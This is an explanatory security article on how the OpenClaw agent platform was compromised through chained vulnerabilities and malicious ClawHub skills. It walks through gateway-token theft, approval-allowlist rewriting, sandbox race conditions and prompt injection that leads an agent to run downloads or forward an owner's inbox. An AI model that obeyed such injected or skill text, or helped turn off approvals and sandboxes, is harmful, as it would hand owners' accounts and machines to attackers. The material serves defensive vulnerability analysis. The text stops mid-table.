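# Persistent compromise of AI agent platforms through chained vulnerabilities and malicious plugin marketplaces

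## How agent platforms work and what persistent compromise means

An AI agent platform is software that connects a language model to tools, files, accounts and messaging channels and runs the actions the model chooses. For example, an agent on such a platform can rename the photographs in a folder, rather than just explain how to do it. To do this kind of work, the agent needs much of its owner's access, including a command line on the owner's computer, the files there, and logins for email and chat. An attacker who takes over the platform gets the same access. A compromise is persistent when the attacker keeps access or influence after a restart, after a patch, or after the owner has removed the original way in.

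Most of the cases researchers documented in 2026 involve OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform that people install on their own computer or server and message through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. ClawHub is its public marketplace for skills, which are installable packages of written instructions that the agent loads and follows.

### OpenClaw's first year

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer who had earlier founded the PDF-software company PSPDFKit, released the software on 24 November 2025 as a weekend project named Clawdbot. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, a scheme for classifying agent platforms, trace what followed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised trademark concerns, and the project became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw two days later. (The usual count of three names leaves one out: in OpenClaw's *Skills (Clawdis)* (2025), a documentation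 page from 20 December, the software is Clawdis.)

Around the time of its last renaming, the project gained 60,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub in four days. On 3 March it reached 250,829 stars and passed React, a web development library that had taken ten years to collect slightly fewer. By late April it had more than 360,000. Stars measure interest rather than installations, so the number of people who ran the software is much less certain. By then over 1,800 people had contributed code to the project, which had neither a steering committee nor a security response team in its first weeks of open contribution. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February, and the project announced a foundation to look after the software.

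OpenClaw uses release dates as its version numbers. The copy of its *Exec approvals* packaged in June 2026, for example, belongs to version 2026.6.9. The project was still revising its documentation in late November. Some defaults changed over time, so a statement about how OpenClaw behaves usually needs a date.

### One request, from message to reply

An owner who is away from home might send a Telegram message asking the agent to find last month's invoices on the home computer and add them up. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) maps the route such a message takes through OpenClaw's source code.

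The message first reaches a channel adapter, the part of OpenClaw that handles Telegram. The adapter checks the sender against a list of permitted users, works out which conversation the message belongs to, and passes it to the Gateway. The Gateway is the central service that authenticates connections, keeps messages within a conversation in order, and passes commands between the other parts. It is an attractive target because any caller it accepts as the owner can use nearly everything behind it.

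Next, OpenClaw builds the prompt. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the system prompt combines the platform's base instructions, a section on the available skills and some context files. OpenClaw sends this to the model along with the conversation so far and the new message. The model can be a commercial one, such as Claude or GPT, or one that runs locally. It returns either text for the owner or a tool call, a structured request for an action. Here the tool call might request a list of the files in a folder. OpenClaw's agent process handles simple requests itself, such as reading a file or fetching a web page. Shell commands instead go back to the Gateway and then to a separate process that runs them on the host, the owner's computer.

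Before running a command, that process checks it against the command allowlist, which contains the commands the agent may run without asking its owner. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, each entry names a program and can also restrict its arguments, and if one line chains several commands, every one must match. The owner can set OpenClaw to refuse unlisted commands or ask for approval. An approval covers the exact command, arguments and working folder. OpenClaw also makes what it describes as a best-effort attempt to tie the approval to the script file involved, and the run fails if that file has changed since approval. This guards against a time-of-check to time-of-use race condition, in which an attacker swaps something after it has passed a check.

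If the owner has set up a sandbox, the command then runs inside a container, a restricted environment meant to isolate the agent's actions from the rest of the host. Otherwise it runs directly in the host's shell, with full access to files and processes. The output goes back to the model, which may make further tool calls, such as opening the invoices or adding the figures. This cycle repeats until the model produces an answer, which the Gateway and the adapter deliver.

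OpenClaw can put two barriers in front of the host, but an ordinary installation may have neither switched on. By April 2026, its documentation described running host commands without allowlist restrictions or approval prompts, which it calls YOLO mode, as "now the default host behavior". According to the same documentation, commands run in a sandbox when one is available and otherwise on the Gateway's own machine. OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, in a version from September, defends the no-prompt setting as a deliberate choice for a single trusted owner. It treats approvals as guardrails for that owner's intentions and recommends sandboxing and separate machines to anyone who needs a strong boundary. That position is defensible for software whose appeal is that it works unattended, but it leaves a default host with little to stop a harmful tool call from reaching the shell, apart from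 any refusals the model learned in training.

Each Gateway is also a single trust boundary. Everyone who can message a tool-enabled agent shares that agent's authority, and OpenClaw describes most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

### What a skill contains and whose authority it has

A skill is a folder that must contain a file named SKILL.md. The file opens with a name and a short description, followed by plain-language instructions, such as which tool to use for a given request and how to use it. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and other files. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SkillProbe*, credit Anthropic with standardising the format as an open specification, and several AI tools now share it. A plugin, by contrast, adds code or tools to the platform itself, though it can also contain skills.

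The text of a skill reaches the model in stages. OpenClaw's *Skills* explains that when a session starts, OpenClaw records which skills are eligible and writes a compact list of them into the system prompt. The full SKILL.md enters the conversation only when the model opens it, and the model reads supporting files later if the instructions call for them. Juejin's *OpenClaw 深度解析(八)*, a Chinese walkthrough of the source code, reproduces the passage that accompanies the list. That passage, headed "Skills (mandatory)", tells the model to scan the descriptions before replying and, if exactly one skill clearly applies, to read that skill's file. If the owner asks the agent to add up invoices, a skill whose description mentions that task could therefore get its whole text into the conversation without the owner naming it.

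Once a skill is loaded, its text becomes part of the prompt. *Inside Claude Code Skills* (2025) describes skills in Anthropic's coding agent, which uses the same format, as "injected instructions" in the main conversation rather than separate processes or external tools. Nothing in the prompt distinguishes the skill author's rights from the owner's. Suwansathit and colleagues call this operator-level trust, because OpenClaw treats a loaded skill as a trusted source of instructions.

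OpenClaw puts tags and a security notice around web pages and emails so that the model can recognise them as outside content. Putting the same notice around a skill would defeat the skill's purpose, which is to tell the agent what to do. The platform could instead limit what each skill can access. OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), the project's own threat model, recommended sandboxing skills in its version of 4 February. That version listed no skill-specific protection against credential theft, explaining that "Skills run with agent privileges." It also recorded that the platform stored access tokens on disk in plain text. *ClawdPwned*, a conference abstract on harmful instructions in the skills repository, lists credit card numbers, LinkedIn logins and cryptocurrency wallets among what a malicious skill could steal.

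OpenClaw's documentation tells users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to read them before enabling them. The software's design is less cautious, because it presents the text of an enabled skill to the model as guidance to follow.

ClawHub shares some risks with npm and PyPI, the public registries for JavaScript and Python packages. On all three, a single command installs a stranger's work, which runs with the user's permissions, and one bad update can reach many machines. ClawHub also borrows some of the registries' machinery, including numbered versions and a lockfile that records what the user installed. It differs in what does the harm and when. npm has traditionally let a package run scripts during installation, and a Python package can run code while it builds; otherwise the code runs only when a program calls it. Installing a skill from ClawHub only downloads a folder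 into the agent's workspace, according to OpenClaw's *Skills* in April 2026. At that time, OpenClaw scanned for dangerous code before installing the extra programs that a skill declared it needed, but it did not run that scan on the plain download.

A malicious skill becomes dangerous when the model reads its file, because the harmful part can be an English sentence, such as a "setup step" instructing the agent to download and run a program. A scanner built to recognise malicious code may miss it. The model may treat the instruction as suspicious and refuse to follow it, whereas code in an npm package runs whenever something calls it. But an agent that complies may already have access to the owner's email, chat accounts and keys, which few JavaScript libraries have.

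### What ClawHub first asked of publishers

Anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could upload a skill to ClawHub. OpenClaw's *ClawHub* describes the age requirement as slowing abuse without blocking legitimate contributors. The upload had to include a SKILL.md file, consist of text files and stay under 50 megabytes. Li and colleagues found no requirement that anyone review a submission's code.

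An automatic filter searched each skill's name, summary, metadata and file paths for suspicious words and patterns, including "malware", "stealer", "wallet" and shortened web links. It did not check the contents of the skill's code, so it would mainly have caught skills that showed signs of malice in those other fields. In the February threat model, OpenClaw rated the filter's effectiveness as low and "easily bypassed", and listed scanning by VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many malware detectors, as still to come. After publication, much of the detection depended on users. Any signed-in user could report a skill, and ClawHub hid a skill once more than three different people had reported it. But someone had to notice a problem first, which is difficult when a skill quietly copies passwords.

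### The vocabulary of compromise

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software's rules forbid. Fort's *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* describes one that his security firm found in OpenClaw's phone-call extension and that the project has since patched. The extension checked callers against its list of approved numbers so loosely that an anonymous caller passed and could reach the agent and its tools. A security advisory is the published notice of such a flaw, with the affected versions and the fix. Researchers filed 470 advisories against OpenClaw between the end of January and mid-April 2026.

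Some of these flaws also receive a CVE, a public identifier for a specific vulnerability. For example, CVE-2026-25253 is a flaw that could let a hostile web page hijack a connection to the Gateway. A CVSS score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much damage would follow. The Gateway flaw scored 8.8 and the phone-call flaw 9.4. These scores do not show whether an attack has taken place.

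Prompt injection is text placed in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. For example, one of the invoices on the home computer might contain a line telling the assistant to forward the owner's inbox to a stranger. Li and colleagues explain that this matters more for agents than for chatbots because an agent can have access to private data, exposure to outside content and the ability to act on other services all at once, so a planted sentence can let an attacker use the owner's access. In its February threat model, OpenClaw rated the remaining risk from direct prompt injection as critical because the platform could detect suspicious text but did not block it. Even so, OpenClaw counts prompt injection as a vulnerability only if the person reporting it shows that the injected text also got past an authentication, policy or sandbox control. Counts of advisories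 will therefore tend to leave out attacks that rely on prompt injection alone.

Privilege escalation means gaining more rights than one was given, as when a device allowed only to send messages gains the ability to change the Gateway's settings. Suwansathit and colleagues observe that attackers on agent platforms often do this by rewriting the policy that governs what the agent may run, whereas attacks on older kinds of software would more likely corrupt memory or exploit the operating system's kernel. A sandbox escape occurs when something crosses from the restricted environment to the host, as when a command that should stay inside a container writes a file into the owner's home folder.

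Persistence is an attacker's ability to keep access or influence after a restart, a patch or the removal of the original entry point. For example, an attacker who has used a flaw to alter the agent's settings may keep that access or influence after the owner updates, because the update replaces the program but not the settings. Saved settings, installed skills and stored memory all persist between sessions.

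### Two ways in

An attacker can enter through a flaw in the platform or through a malicious package that the owner installs. To exploit a flaw, the attacker must be able to reach the vulnerable part, for example through a Gateway exposed to the internet or a web page that the owner visits, and patching fixes the flaw. A malicious package works without a flaw because, once installed, it has the same authority as every other skill. Updating OpenClaw does not remove it.

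A platform vulnerability can give an attacker the foothold to install a malicious plugin, and a malicious plugin can give an attacker the foothold to exploit a vulnerability. GitLab's advisory database records a bug in how OpenClaw installed the downloads that a skill requests. The skill's own metadata named the destination folder, and without a strict check, a malicious skill could write files outside the area reserved for it. Only administrators could use this installation route, which limits the risk somewhat, but an administrator could still install a malicious skill in good faith.

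Conversely, a flaw that lets an attacker write a single file may be enough to plant a skill. Skills in the agent's workspace override built-in skills of the same name, and OpenClaw's November 2026 documentation describes a watcher, on by default, that loads changed skill files into an existing session at the agent's next turn. Under OpenClaw's trust model, anyone who can modify the platform's state folder on the host counts as a trusted operator, so an intruder with that access no longer needs the original flaw. The project's threat model classifies installing a malicious skill as persistence rather than initial access, which fits this use.

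A third advisory shows how the two routes can combine through the model. OpenClaw gave the agent a tool for changing the Gateway's configuration and protected sensitive settings with a hand-written list of forbidden changes, but the list was not kept up to date as the configuration grew. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* reports that a model with access to the tool, if influenced by injected text, could save unsafe changes to settings that affected command execution, network traffic and the forwarding of credentials. The advisory describes what the flaw made possible, not an actual attack. A malicious skill could have supplied the injected text, and the altered settings could have remained after the owner deleted the skill.

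## How a stolen gateway token gave control of the host

A gateway token is a secret string that a caller sends to OpenClaw's Gateway to prove it acts for the owner. Anyone who steals the token and can reach the Gateway can issue commands to it as the owner. In early 2026, researchers described two attacks that use a stolen token to run commands on the host. One begins when the owner opens a link, and the other begins when the agent makes a tool call. OpenClaw has patched both.

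### The link attack, CVE-2026-25253

The Gateway serves a control page, which the owner opens in a browser to chat with the agent and change its settings. The browser stores the token so the owner does not have to enter it each time. In versions before 2026.1.29, the link that opened the page could also set the address of the Gateway it connected to.

depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), a security company's account of its own discovery, traces the flaw through three source files. Code in one saved the address from the link, code in another connected to it immediately, and code in the third put the token in the opening message. Each step looks harmless by itself. Together they let an attacker write a link that opened the owner's control page with the attacker's server as the Gateway, and the owner's browser then sent that server the token.

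An attacker could use the token immediately against a Gateway exposed to the internet. According to depthfirst, most people ran OpenClaw so that it accepted connections only from its own machine, but this did not protect them. The token left through an outbound connection made by the owner's browser, as the advisory text in GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* points out, so blocking inbound connections did not stop the theft. A script on the attacker's page, running in the owner's browser, could then connect to the Gateway on the owner's machine and present the token. Browsers normally prevent a page on one site from interacting freely with another site or with a service on the user's computer, but they do not apply that rule to WebSockets, the two-way connections that the Gateway uses. The server has to check which site a WebSocket connection comes from, and OpenClaw's Gateway did not.

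The token carried administrator rights. depthfirst's researcher used them to change two settings, so that OpenClaw stopped asking the owner to approve commands and ran them on the host instead of in a container. The researcher then sent a command through the Gateway. The attack needed no flaw in the sandbox, because an administrator could turn the sandbox off. The command also bypassed the model, so any refusals the model had learned could not block it. *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (Branquinho, 2026) describes a variant from the security company Ethiack in which the attacker's script messaged the agent to ask it to run the commands. In both demonstrations, the owner only had to visit a web page.

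Version 2026.1.29 made the control page ask for confirmation before switching to a new gateway address. That stopped the silent theft, though an owner could still click through the prompt. According to SonicWall's *From Token Theft to Full System Takeover*, later updates added the missing check on where a connection comes from. The Gateway now accepts connections from pages on its own address, from pages on the same machine when the request is also local, and from sites the owner has listed. Neither fix limits what someone can do with a stolen administrator's token, so depthfirst advised owners who suspected a leak to replace their tokens as well as update.

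Ethiack's automated testing agent found the flaw on 26 January 2026, in about an hour and forty minutes, and the company reported it the same day. OpenClaw added the fix to its main code on 28 January and, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026), released the patched version on 30 January. depthfirst, which had reported the same bug independently, published its account on 1 February. The CVE entry appeared that day too, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), and the advisory appeared in GitHub's database on 2 February.

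### The tool-call chain

Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University reconstructed the other attack by comparing OpenClaw's code before and after a series of patches. They don't report testing the whole chain on a running installation, so the evidence for this attack is weaker than for the link attack, which two companies carried out from start to finish.

The chain starts with an option in some of the agent's tools that sets which Gateway a call uses. The code accepted any address, on the assumption that callers would only supply legitimate Gateways, so an attacker who could influence the call could make OpenClaw connect to a server they chose. The code for outbound messages had the same flaw. The fix makes the outbound code ignore supplied addresses on the affected routes, and limits the tools to the Gateway's port on the same machine or a remote Gateway that the owner has configured.

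OpenClaw's client then exposed the token by sending its credentials while opening the connection, before it had any evidence that a real Gateway was at the other end. The attacker's server only had to receive the connection attempt. OpenClaw closed this leak with a separate change, *Security: Prevent gateway credential exfiltration via URL override*, numbered earlier than the address restrictions. A tool call that names a different Gateway now fails unless it supplies credentials explicitly. In July 2026, GitLab listed an advisory for a narrower version of the problem, in which a message-forwarding feature could still send Gateway credentials to an address chosen by the model, but only one on the same machine.

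With the token, the attacker could connect to the Gateway as an operator, OpenClaw's term for a trusted user. The Gateway passes certain instructions to the process that runs commands on the host, and one of these instructions replaced the saved approval settings, including the command allowlist. Permission to run commands also allowed an operator to change these settings. The attacker could therefore add programs to the allowlist, and OpenClaw would run them without asking the owner.

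The patch, OpenClaw's *fix(gateway): block node.invoke exec approvals*, makes the Gateway refuse to read or replace the approval settings by this route. It probably shipped in version 2026.2.14, since the changelog lists it beside a fix that Sonatype's *CVE-2026-26325* places in that release. The patch's test connects as an operator with only write permission. The refusal message directs callers to a separate method for editing approvals, and OpenClaw still documented a command for editing a remote host's approvals in June 2026, so the patch closed one route without removing the ability to edit approvals remotely. A thief with a full administrator's token, like the one stolen in the link attack, would probably not have needed the blocked route.

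### What the attacker must already influence

Suwansathit and colleagues call the result a "complete unauthenticated remote code execution path from an LLM tool call". It is unauthenticated in that the attacker starts without a password or token and obtains one along the way. But because the path begins with a tool call, the attacker must already be able to influence what the agent does, for example through prompt injection, a malicious skill or permission to message the agent. Finding a Gateway online is therefore not enough to attack it. If the attacker relies on prompt injection, the model may also ignore the planted text.

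OpenClaw's advisory on the address option, however, describes limits on who can exploit it. OSV's *OpenClaw Gateway tool allowed unrestricted gatewayUrl override* (2026) states that triggering the flaw requires the ability to invoke the affected tools, which typical installations limit to authenticated operators and trusted automation. It calls the flaw "not a drive-by issue for arbitrary internet users" unless a deployment lets untrusted people trigger those calls. These limits cover who may give the agent orders, but the agent also reads web pages and emails written by people with no such permission. OpenClaw drew this distinction itself in a May 2026 advisory on another flaw, OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), which states that the model "is not a trusted principal" under its security model. If the model is untrusted, a tool call from an operator's own agent can still carry an outsider's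 instructions.

After stealing the token, the attacker must also be able to reach the Gateway. In the link attack, the owner's browser made that connection. In the attack described by Suwansathit and colleagues, the attacker connects directly, which would work against an exposed Gateway but not against one that accepts only local connections. To reach a local-only Gateway, the attacker would need another route, such as the owner's browser before OpenClaw added the origin check, or further tool calls by the manipulated agent. The attacker needs no credentials at the start but must have influence over the agent and a route to the Gateway, a description the evidence supports better than "unauthenticated".

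### Why the separate scores mislead

In their conclusion, Suwansathit and colleagues describe the chain as three advisories, each of moderate severity. The paper's references do not match its three steps, and the two advisories it cites by label have higher public ratings. OSV's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026) rates the link attack at 8.8 (High). VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.2.14* rates CVE-2026-28466 at 9.4 (Critical) on a newer version of the CVSS scale.

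CVE-2026-28466 is a separate flaw from the rewritten allowlist. According to GCVE's *OpenClaw Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Node Invoke Approval Bypass* (2026), a caller could add internal fields to a command request that marked it as already approved, and the process on the host would accept them. Since version 2026.2.14, the Gateway has removed these fields unless they match a real approval record for the same device. In early February, someone with a stolen token could therefore bypass the owner's approval in at least two ways, by forging approval for a single command or by changing the allowlist for all later ones.

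The paper's broader point survives these corrections, as the advisory matching its first step shows. The flaw in the address option, which GitLab lists as CVE-2026-26322, scored 7.6. OpenClaw said it usually caused an outbound connection attempt followed by errors or timeouts, and allowed limited network probing in some setups. The advisory does not mention a stolen token. The earlier credentials fix may explain this, since OpenClaw probably no longer sent the token automatically by version 2026.2.13. But the advisory also covers all previous versions, including those that did send it.

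In a January version, the address flaw could give an attacker the gateway credential that the forged-approval flaw required. Individual CVSS scores omit this dependency because they take each flaw's preconditions as given, and a higher score for either flaw would not reveal it. Suppose an owner still running that version in early March reads the two advisories separately. The owner could reasonably postpone the update after reading either one, because the address flaw appears to cause failed connections, and the forged-approval flaw, though critical, requires a valid credential that the owner has not shared with anyone.

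### The approval list as a foothold

OpenClaw keeps command approvals in a file on the machine that runs the commands. When an owner chooses "Always allow", OpenClaw adds an entry to that file so it doesn't ask again. An entry written by an attacker works the same way. The February patch stopped people from rewriting the file through the side route, but it did not remove entries they had already added. Replacing the stolen token does not remove them either.

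How much an allowlist entry permits depends on the program. According to OpenClaw's spring 2026 documentation, an entry matched only the program's location and left the owner responsible for its arguments. Approving a simple search tool would give an attacker little, but approving a general-purpose interpreter could allow almost anything, because it runs whatever code it receives. OpenClaw offered a stricter setting that still required approval for code passed directly to an interpreter. The file that holds the allowlist can also hold the setting that turns off approval prompts. OpenClaw applies the stricter of this file and its main configuration, so an attacker who loosened only the configuration could still be restricted by the owner's approval rules on the host.

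To run anything after changing the list, the attacker still needs either a later tool call, perhaps prompted by a planted email, or another working token. The permission that persists is easy to overlook because there may be no malicious program for a virus scanner to find, and the entry sits among others that the owner approved. The control page shows when each entry was last used, so an owner who checks it has some chance of noticing. The foothold matters less on newer default installations, where host commands run without approval anyway.

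### Whether attackers used these paths

The evidence for real attacks through the link flaw is thin. On 3 February, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded only proof-of-concept exploitation, in an assessment reproduced by GCVE (2026). A day later, the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) reported no confirmed widespread exploitation. VulnCheck, a vulnerability intelligence company, added the flaw to its own list of exploited vulnerabilities on 19 February, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), but that entry gives only the date and doesn't describe an incident.

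The same day, Cheek (2026) named the flaw among several methods attackers were using, in *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups*, a post for the security company Flare. Cheek attaches the CVE number to ClawHavoc, a campaign that spread malware through marketplace skills and did not depend on the link flaw. Cheek describes no case of a victim opening a malicious link. The listing and the post are reasons not to rule out exploitation, but they do not establish it. Suwansathit and colleagues report no attacks that used the tool-call chain.

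Researchers did observe criminals stealing a gateway token by a simpler method. In February the security company Hudson Rock found that an infostealer, malware that collects passwords and keys, had copied one victim's OpenClaw configuration. According to Infostealers, a site that covers such malware, the stolen data included the gateway token and the private key that identifies the victim's device. Hudson Rock's Alon Gal told The Hacker News that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, which criminals have used since 2018. It wasn't designed to target OpenClaw and copied the files during a broad search for sensitive data. A thief could use the token to connect from elsewhere if the victim's Gateway was exposed. Neither of OpenClaw's patches would have prevented the theft, because the malware read the token directly from the disk.

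## Claw Chain, the four OpenClaw flaws disclosed in May 2026

In April 2026 the data security company Cyera found four flaws in OpenClaw, which it named Claw Chain. Two let file operations cross the boundary of one kind of OpenClaw sandbox while it was still running, whereas in the link attack an attacker who held the owner's token could turn the sandbox off. The other two were a gap in the command allowlist and an error in how OpenClaw recognised requests from its owner. Cyera's *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that an attacker with a foothold in the agent could combine the four to steal data, take control of the platform and keep that control.

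OpenClaw fixed all four flaws in version 2026.4.22. According to Cyera's timeline, Cyera reported them privately on 22 April, and OpenClaw published its advisories and merged the fixes the next day. Cyera announced the flaws on 15 May, and the first press reports appeared the same day. The Hacker News credits the discovery to the researcher Vladimir Tokarev.

### Swapping a folder between the check and the write

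Two of the flaws were in the code that connects OpenClaw to OpenShell, a sandbox manager from Nvidia. According to OpenClaw's *OpenShell*, the default mirror mode keeps the master copy of the agent's files on the owner's machine. OpenClaw copies them into the sandbox before each command and copies the results back after it. When the agent uses its file tools instead of a shell command, OpenClaw's own code works on the master copy. That code runs outside the sandbox, so it has to keep every operation inside the workspace, the folder set aside for the agent.

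CVE-2026-44112 is a race condition in how that code wrote files. Suppose the agent is saving an invoice summary in a workspace folder named "reports", and an attacker wants the file written elsewhere on the host.

| Moment | What happens | Where the path now leads |
|---|---|---|
| Check | OpenClaw confirms that the summary's path is inside the workspace. | The real "reports" folder |
| Swap | The attacker replaces "reports" with a symbolic link to a folder outside the workspace. | The outside folder |
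| Use | OpenClaw writes to the path it checked, and the operating system follows the link. | The outside folder |

A symbolic link is a file system entry that redirects whatever opens it to another location. OpenClaw's check was correct when it ran. The mistake was looking up the path by name again to write the file, because by then the name could lead elsewhere. The gap may last only a fraction of a second, but the attacker can keep trying, since a failed attempt usually just puts the file where it should have gone.

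CVE-2026-44113 is the same error in the code that read files. An attacker who won that race could make OpenClaw return the contents of a file outside the workspace, such as a configuration file or a file that stored a password.

To fix reading, OpenClaw now opens the file first, refusing to follow links where the operating system allows that, and then checks the opened file's real location before returning any of its contents, according to OSV's *GHSA-5h3g-6xhh-rg6p* (2026). OpenClaw keeps reading the file it opened even if someone later changes what the file's name points to. For writing, according to OSV's *GHSA-wppj-c6mr-83jj* (2026), OpenClaw now works out the real destination, rejects unsafe links anywhere along the path, and uses write functions confined to the workspace.

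The two advisories and Cyera's report don't explain how code inside the sandbox would swap a folder on the host at the right moment. Mirror mode is one possible route, because it copies changes made in the sandbox back to the host after each command. OpenClaw's documentation now states that this copying never transfers symbolic links, and that commands and file operations on the same workspace wait for each other. Both rules would make the swap harder.

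The two race flaws were probably not exploitable for most owners, because sandboxing was off by default. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* as it stood in May 2026, owners who turned it on got Docker, a common container system, unless they also chose OpenShell. The races therefore affected people who had taken more care than usual. The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors* reports that NemoClaw, Nvidia's security layer for companies running OpenClaw, would not have helped, because the errors were in OpenClaw's own sandbox code. OpenClaw made the fixes in its own package, which is consistent with that explanation.

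### Two similar races in March

OpenClaw had fixed races of this kind twice in the previous month. GitLab's *GHSA-mj4p-rc52-m843* (2026) describes one of them. OpenClaw checked a file's final destination, but it first wrote the contents to a temporary file without making sure that file's parent folder stayed the same. An attacker who redirected the folder in time could make the temporary file appear outside the permitted area. Version 2026.3.11 fixed this.

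The other March flaw was even more similar to the new ones. The code that read files from remote sandboxes checked a path and then read the file in a separate step, according to an advisory reproduced in Averlon's *GHSA-9p3r-hh9g-5cmg*. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.3.31, about three weeks before Cyera reported the same pattern in OpenShell's file handling. OpenShell support reuses the remote file code and adds mirror mode. The April advisory on file writes refers to a "local mount root", so the new flaws were probably in the mirror-mode code, which the March fix would not have covered.

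Snyk, a software security company, had earlier found two other ways around the sandbox, neither of which involved a race condition. In both, OpenClaw's configuration defined a boundary that the running software did not enforce.

### A command that changes after approval

CVE-2026-44115 involves a similar delay between checking and using, but with the text of a command instead of a file. If a command contains the name of an environment variable, marked with a dollar sign, the shell replaces it with the variable's value before running the command. That value can be a secret, because programs often keep API keys and access tokens in environment variables.

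OpenClaw checked commands against the allowlist before the shell replaced variables with their values. It already rejected several risky patterns, but it missed simple variables inside a heredoc, a block of text passed to a command as input. The shell expands variables in a heredoc unless the marker that opens it is in quotation marks, so an allowed command that appeared to print harmless text could print a key. According to GCVE's *GHSA-X3H8-JRGH-P8JX* (2026), OpenClaw's analyser now reads the body of each heredoc and rejects anything the shell would expand, while still permitting quoted blocks and plain text.

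An earlier OpenClaw patch, *fix(security): block command substitution in unquoted heredoc bodies*, had closed part of this gap. It blocked expressions that make the shell run a second command and insert its output. The patch searched for three markers but not for the plain form of a variable.

Cyera says the remaining gap can only expose data, but according to VulnCheck's description in OSV's *CVE-2026-44115* (2026), attackers can use it to "execute unapproved commands at runtime". The earlier patch supports Cyera's reading because it had already blocked the usual ways of running a second command from a heredoc. But the April fix also covers a trick that splits an expression across lines. That trick may have let some of the blocked forms through, so VulnCheck could also be right.

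The same problem appeared elsewhere in OpenClaw. In February, GitLab's *GHSA-xvhf-x56f-2hpp* (2026) described supposedly safe text tools that could read arbitrary files because the shell expanded their arguments after the check. A July advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-mhq8-78pj-5j79* (2026), describes a version of the problem on other machines paired with OpenClaw.

### An ownership flag that the caller could set

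OpenClaw reserves some tools for the owner, including those that change the Gateway's configuration, schedule future jobs and manage connected machines. Programs that OpenClaw starts on the host can reach its tools through a local service based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The service listens on the loopback interface, which only programs on the same machine can reach.

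CVE-2026-44118 let a program with an ordinary token claim the owner's powers. Each program authenticated with a token, and its requests included a flag that indicated whether they came from the owner. OpenClaw set that flag in an environment variable when it started the program, but the program could change it. The service checked the token properly but accepted the flag without checking it against anything.

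According to OpenClaw's description of the fix, quoted by The Hacker News, the service now issues different tokens for owners and non-owners, decides a caller's status from the token alone, and ignores the old flag. OffSeq's *GHSA-rj6p-xmxr-qj4h* reports a related flaw in versions before 2026.4.24 that still let non-owners bypass the rules for owner-only tools on the same local service. An owner who stopped updating at 2026.4.22 had all four Claw Chain fixes but was still exposed to that flaw if the service was in use.

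### Which steps the attacker needs

Cyera's 15 May announcement, *Claw Chain* (2026), describes a four-stage attack using the flaws. First, a malicious plugin, a prompt injection or other outside input gets the attacker's code running inside the OpenShell sandbox. The attacker then steals data with the read race and the heredoc flaw, gains the owner's privileges with the ownership flag, and plants a backdoor with the write race. Cyera calls this a realistic attack path but does not report carrying it out from start to finish.

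The attacker needs a foothold first, and none of the four flaws provides one. The order of the later stages matters much less. Cyera's longer report describes the two races and the ownership flaw as usable "in parallel" from the same foothold, and the heredoc flaw as a separate option where an installation uses the allowlist. In the tool-call chain, by contrast, the attacker had to steal a token before they could rewrite the allowlist. The Claw Chain flaws mostly do not depend on one another in this way, so blocking one would leave the others usable.

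The write race alone could give an attacker persistence. OpenClaw's process on the host usually runs with the owner's permissions, so a redirected write could alter a settings file or a startup script. The attacker would have to locate such a file, which might be possible by reading other files first or guessing a standard location, and something would have to load it later. An attacker who only wants lasting influence over the agent may not need the write race. If the owner has given the sandbox write access to the workspace, the foothold may be enough to change the skills stored there.

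The ownership flaw adds control over OpenClaw's own functions. An attacker could use it to schedule a job that keeps restarting the agent with the attacker's instructions, achieving persistence without having to win a race or use OpenShell. The flaw also exposed the Gateway's security settings. If the attacker could switch off the sandbox there, as depthfirst's researcher did in the link attack, the two file races would be unnecessary. The flaw also gave access to the management of other machines connected to the Gateway, which writing to one host's files would not directly provide.

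How useful forging the flag is to an attacker depends on whose session they have taken over. If the owner asks the agent to read an email that contains an injected instruction, the resulting requests may already carry the owner's status, in which case forging the flag gains the attacker nothing. The flaw matters more when the agent is in a group chat or a customer-service channel, where strangers can talk to it but are supposed to have fewer privileges than the owner.

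Cyera's four-stage sequence also leaves a gap between the foothold and the ownership flaw. Exploiting the ownership flaw requires a valid token and access to the host's loopback interface, but a sandbox normally has a separate network, and Cyera does not explain how code confined to OpenShell would reach the service. The read race might expose a usable token, which would link it to the ownership flaw, but Cyera does not describe that either. The ownership flaw is easier to exploit from a program already running on the host.

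The heredoc flaw would also be of limited use in a sandboxed attack. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* documentation states that sandboxed commands do not inherit the host's environment variables, so the flaw would expose only the values that the owner had chosen to pass in. The host's keys were at risk mainly when an allowlisted command ran on the host. Where the owner had no allowlist, as on newer default installations, an attacker could print the variables without using the flaw.

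### Why the write race scored both 5.3 and 9.6

Cyera rates the write race 9.6, which is critical. GitHub's advisory database, which OSV reproduces, rates it 5.3 on CVSS 3.1 and 6.0 on CVSS 4.0, both medium. The official CVE record, VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026), gives scores of 9.6 and 8.4, one for each version of the scale, based on the same assumptions. VulnCheck and GitHub therefore disagree about the severity, and the score in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) falls between theirs.

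| Assumption (CVSS 3.1) | GitHub | NVD | VulnCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the attack | High | High | Low |
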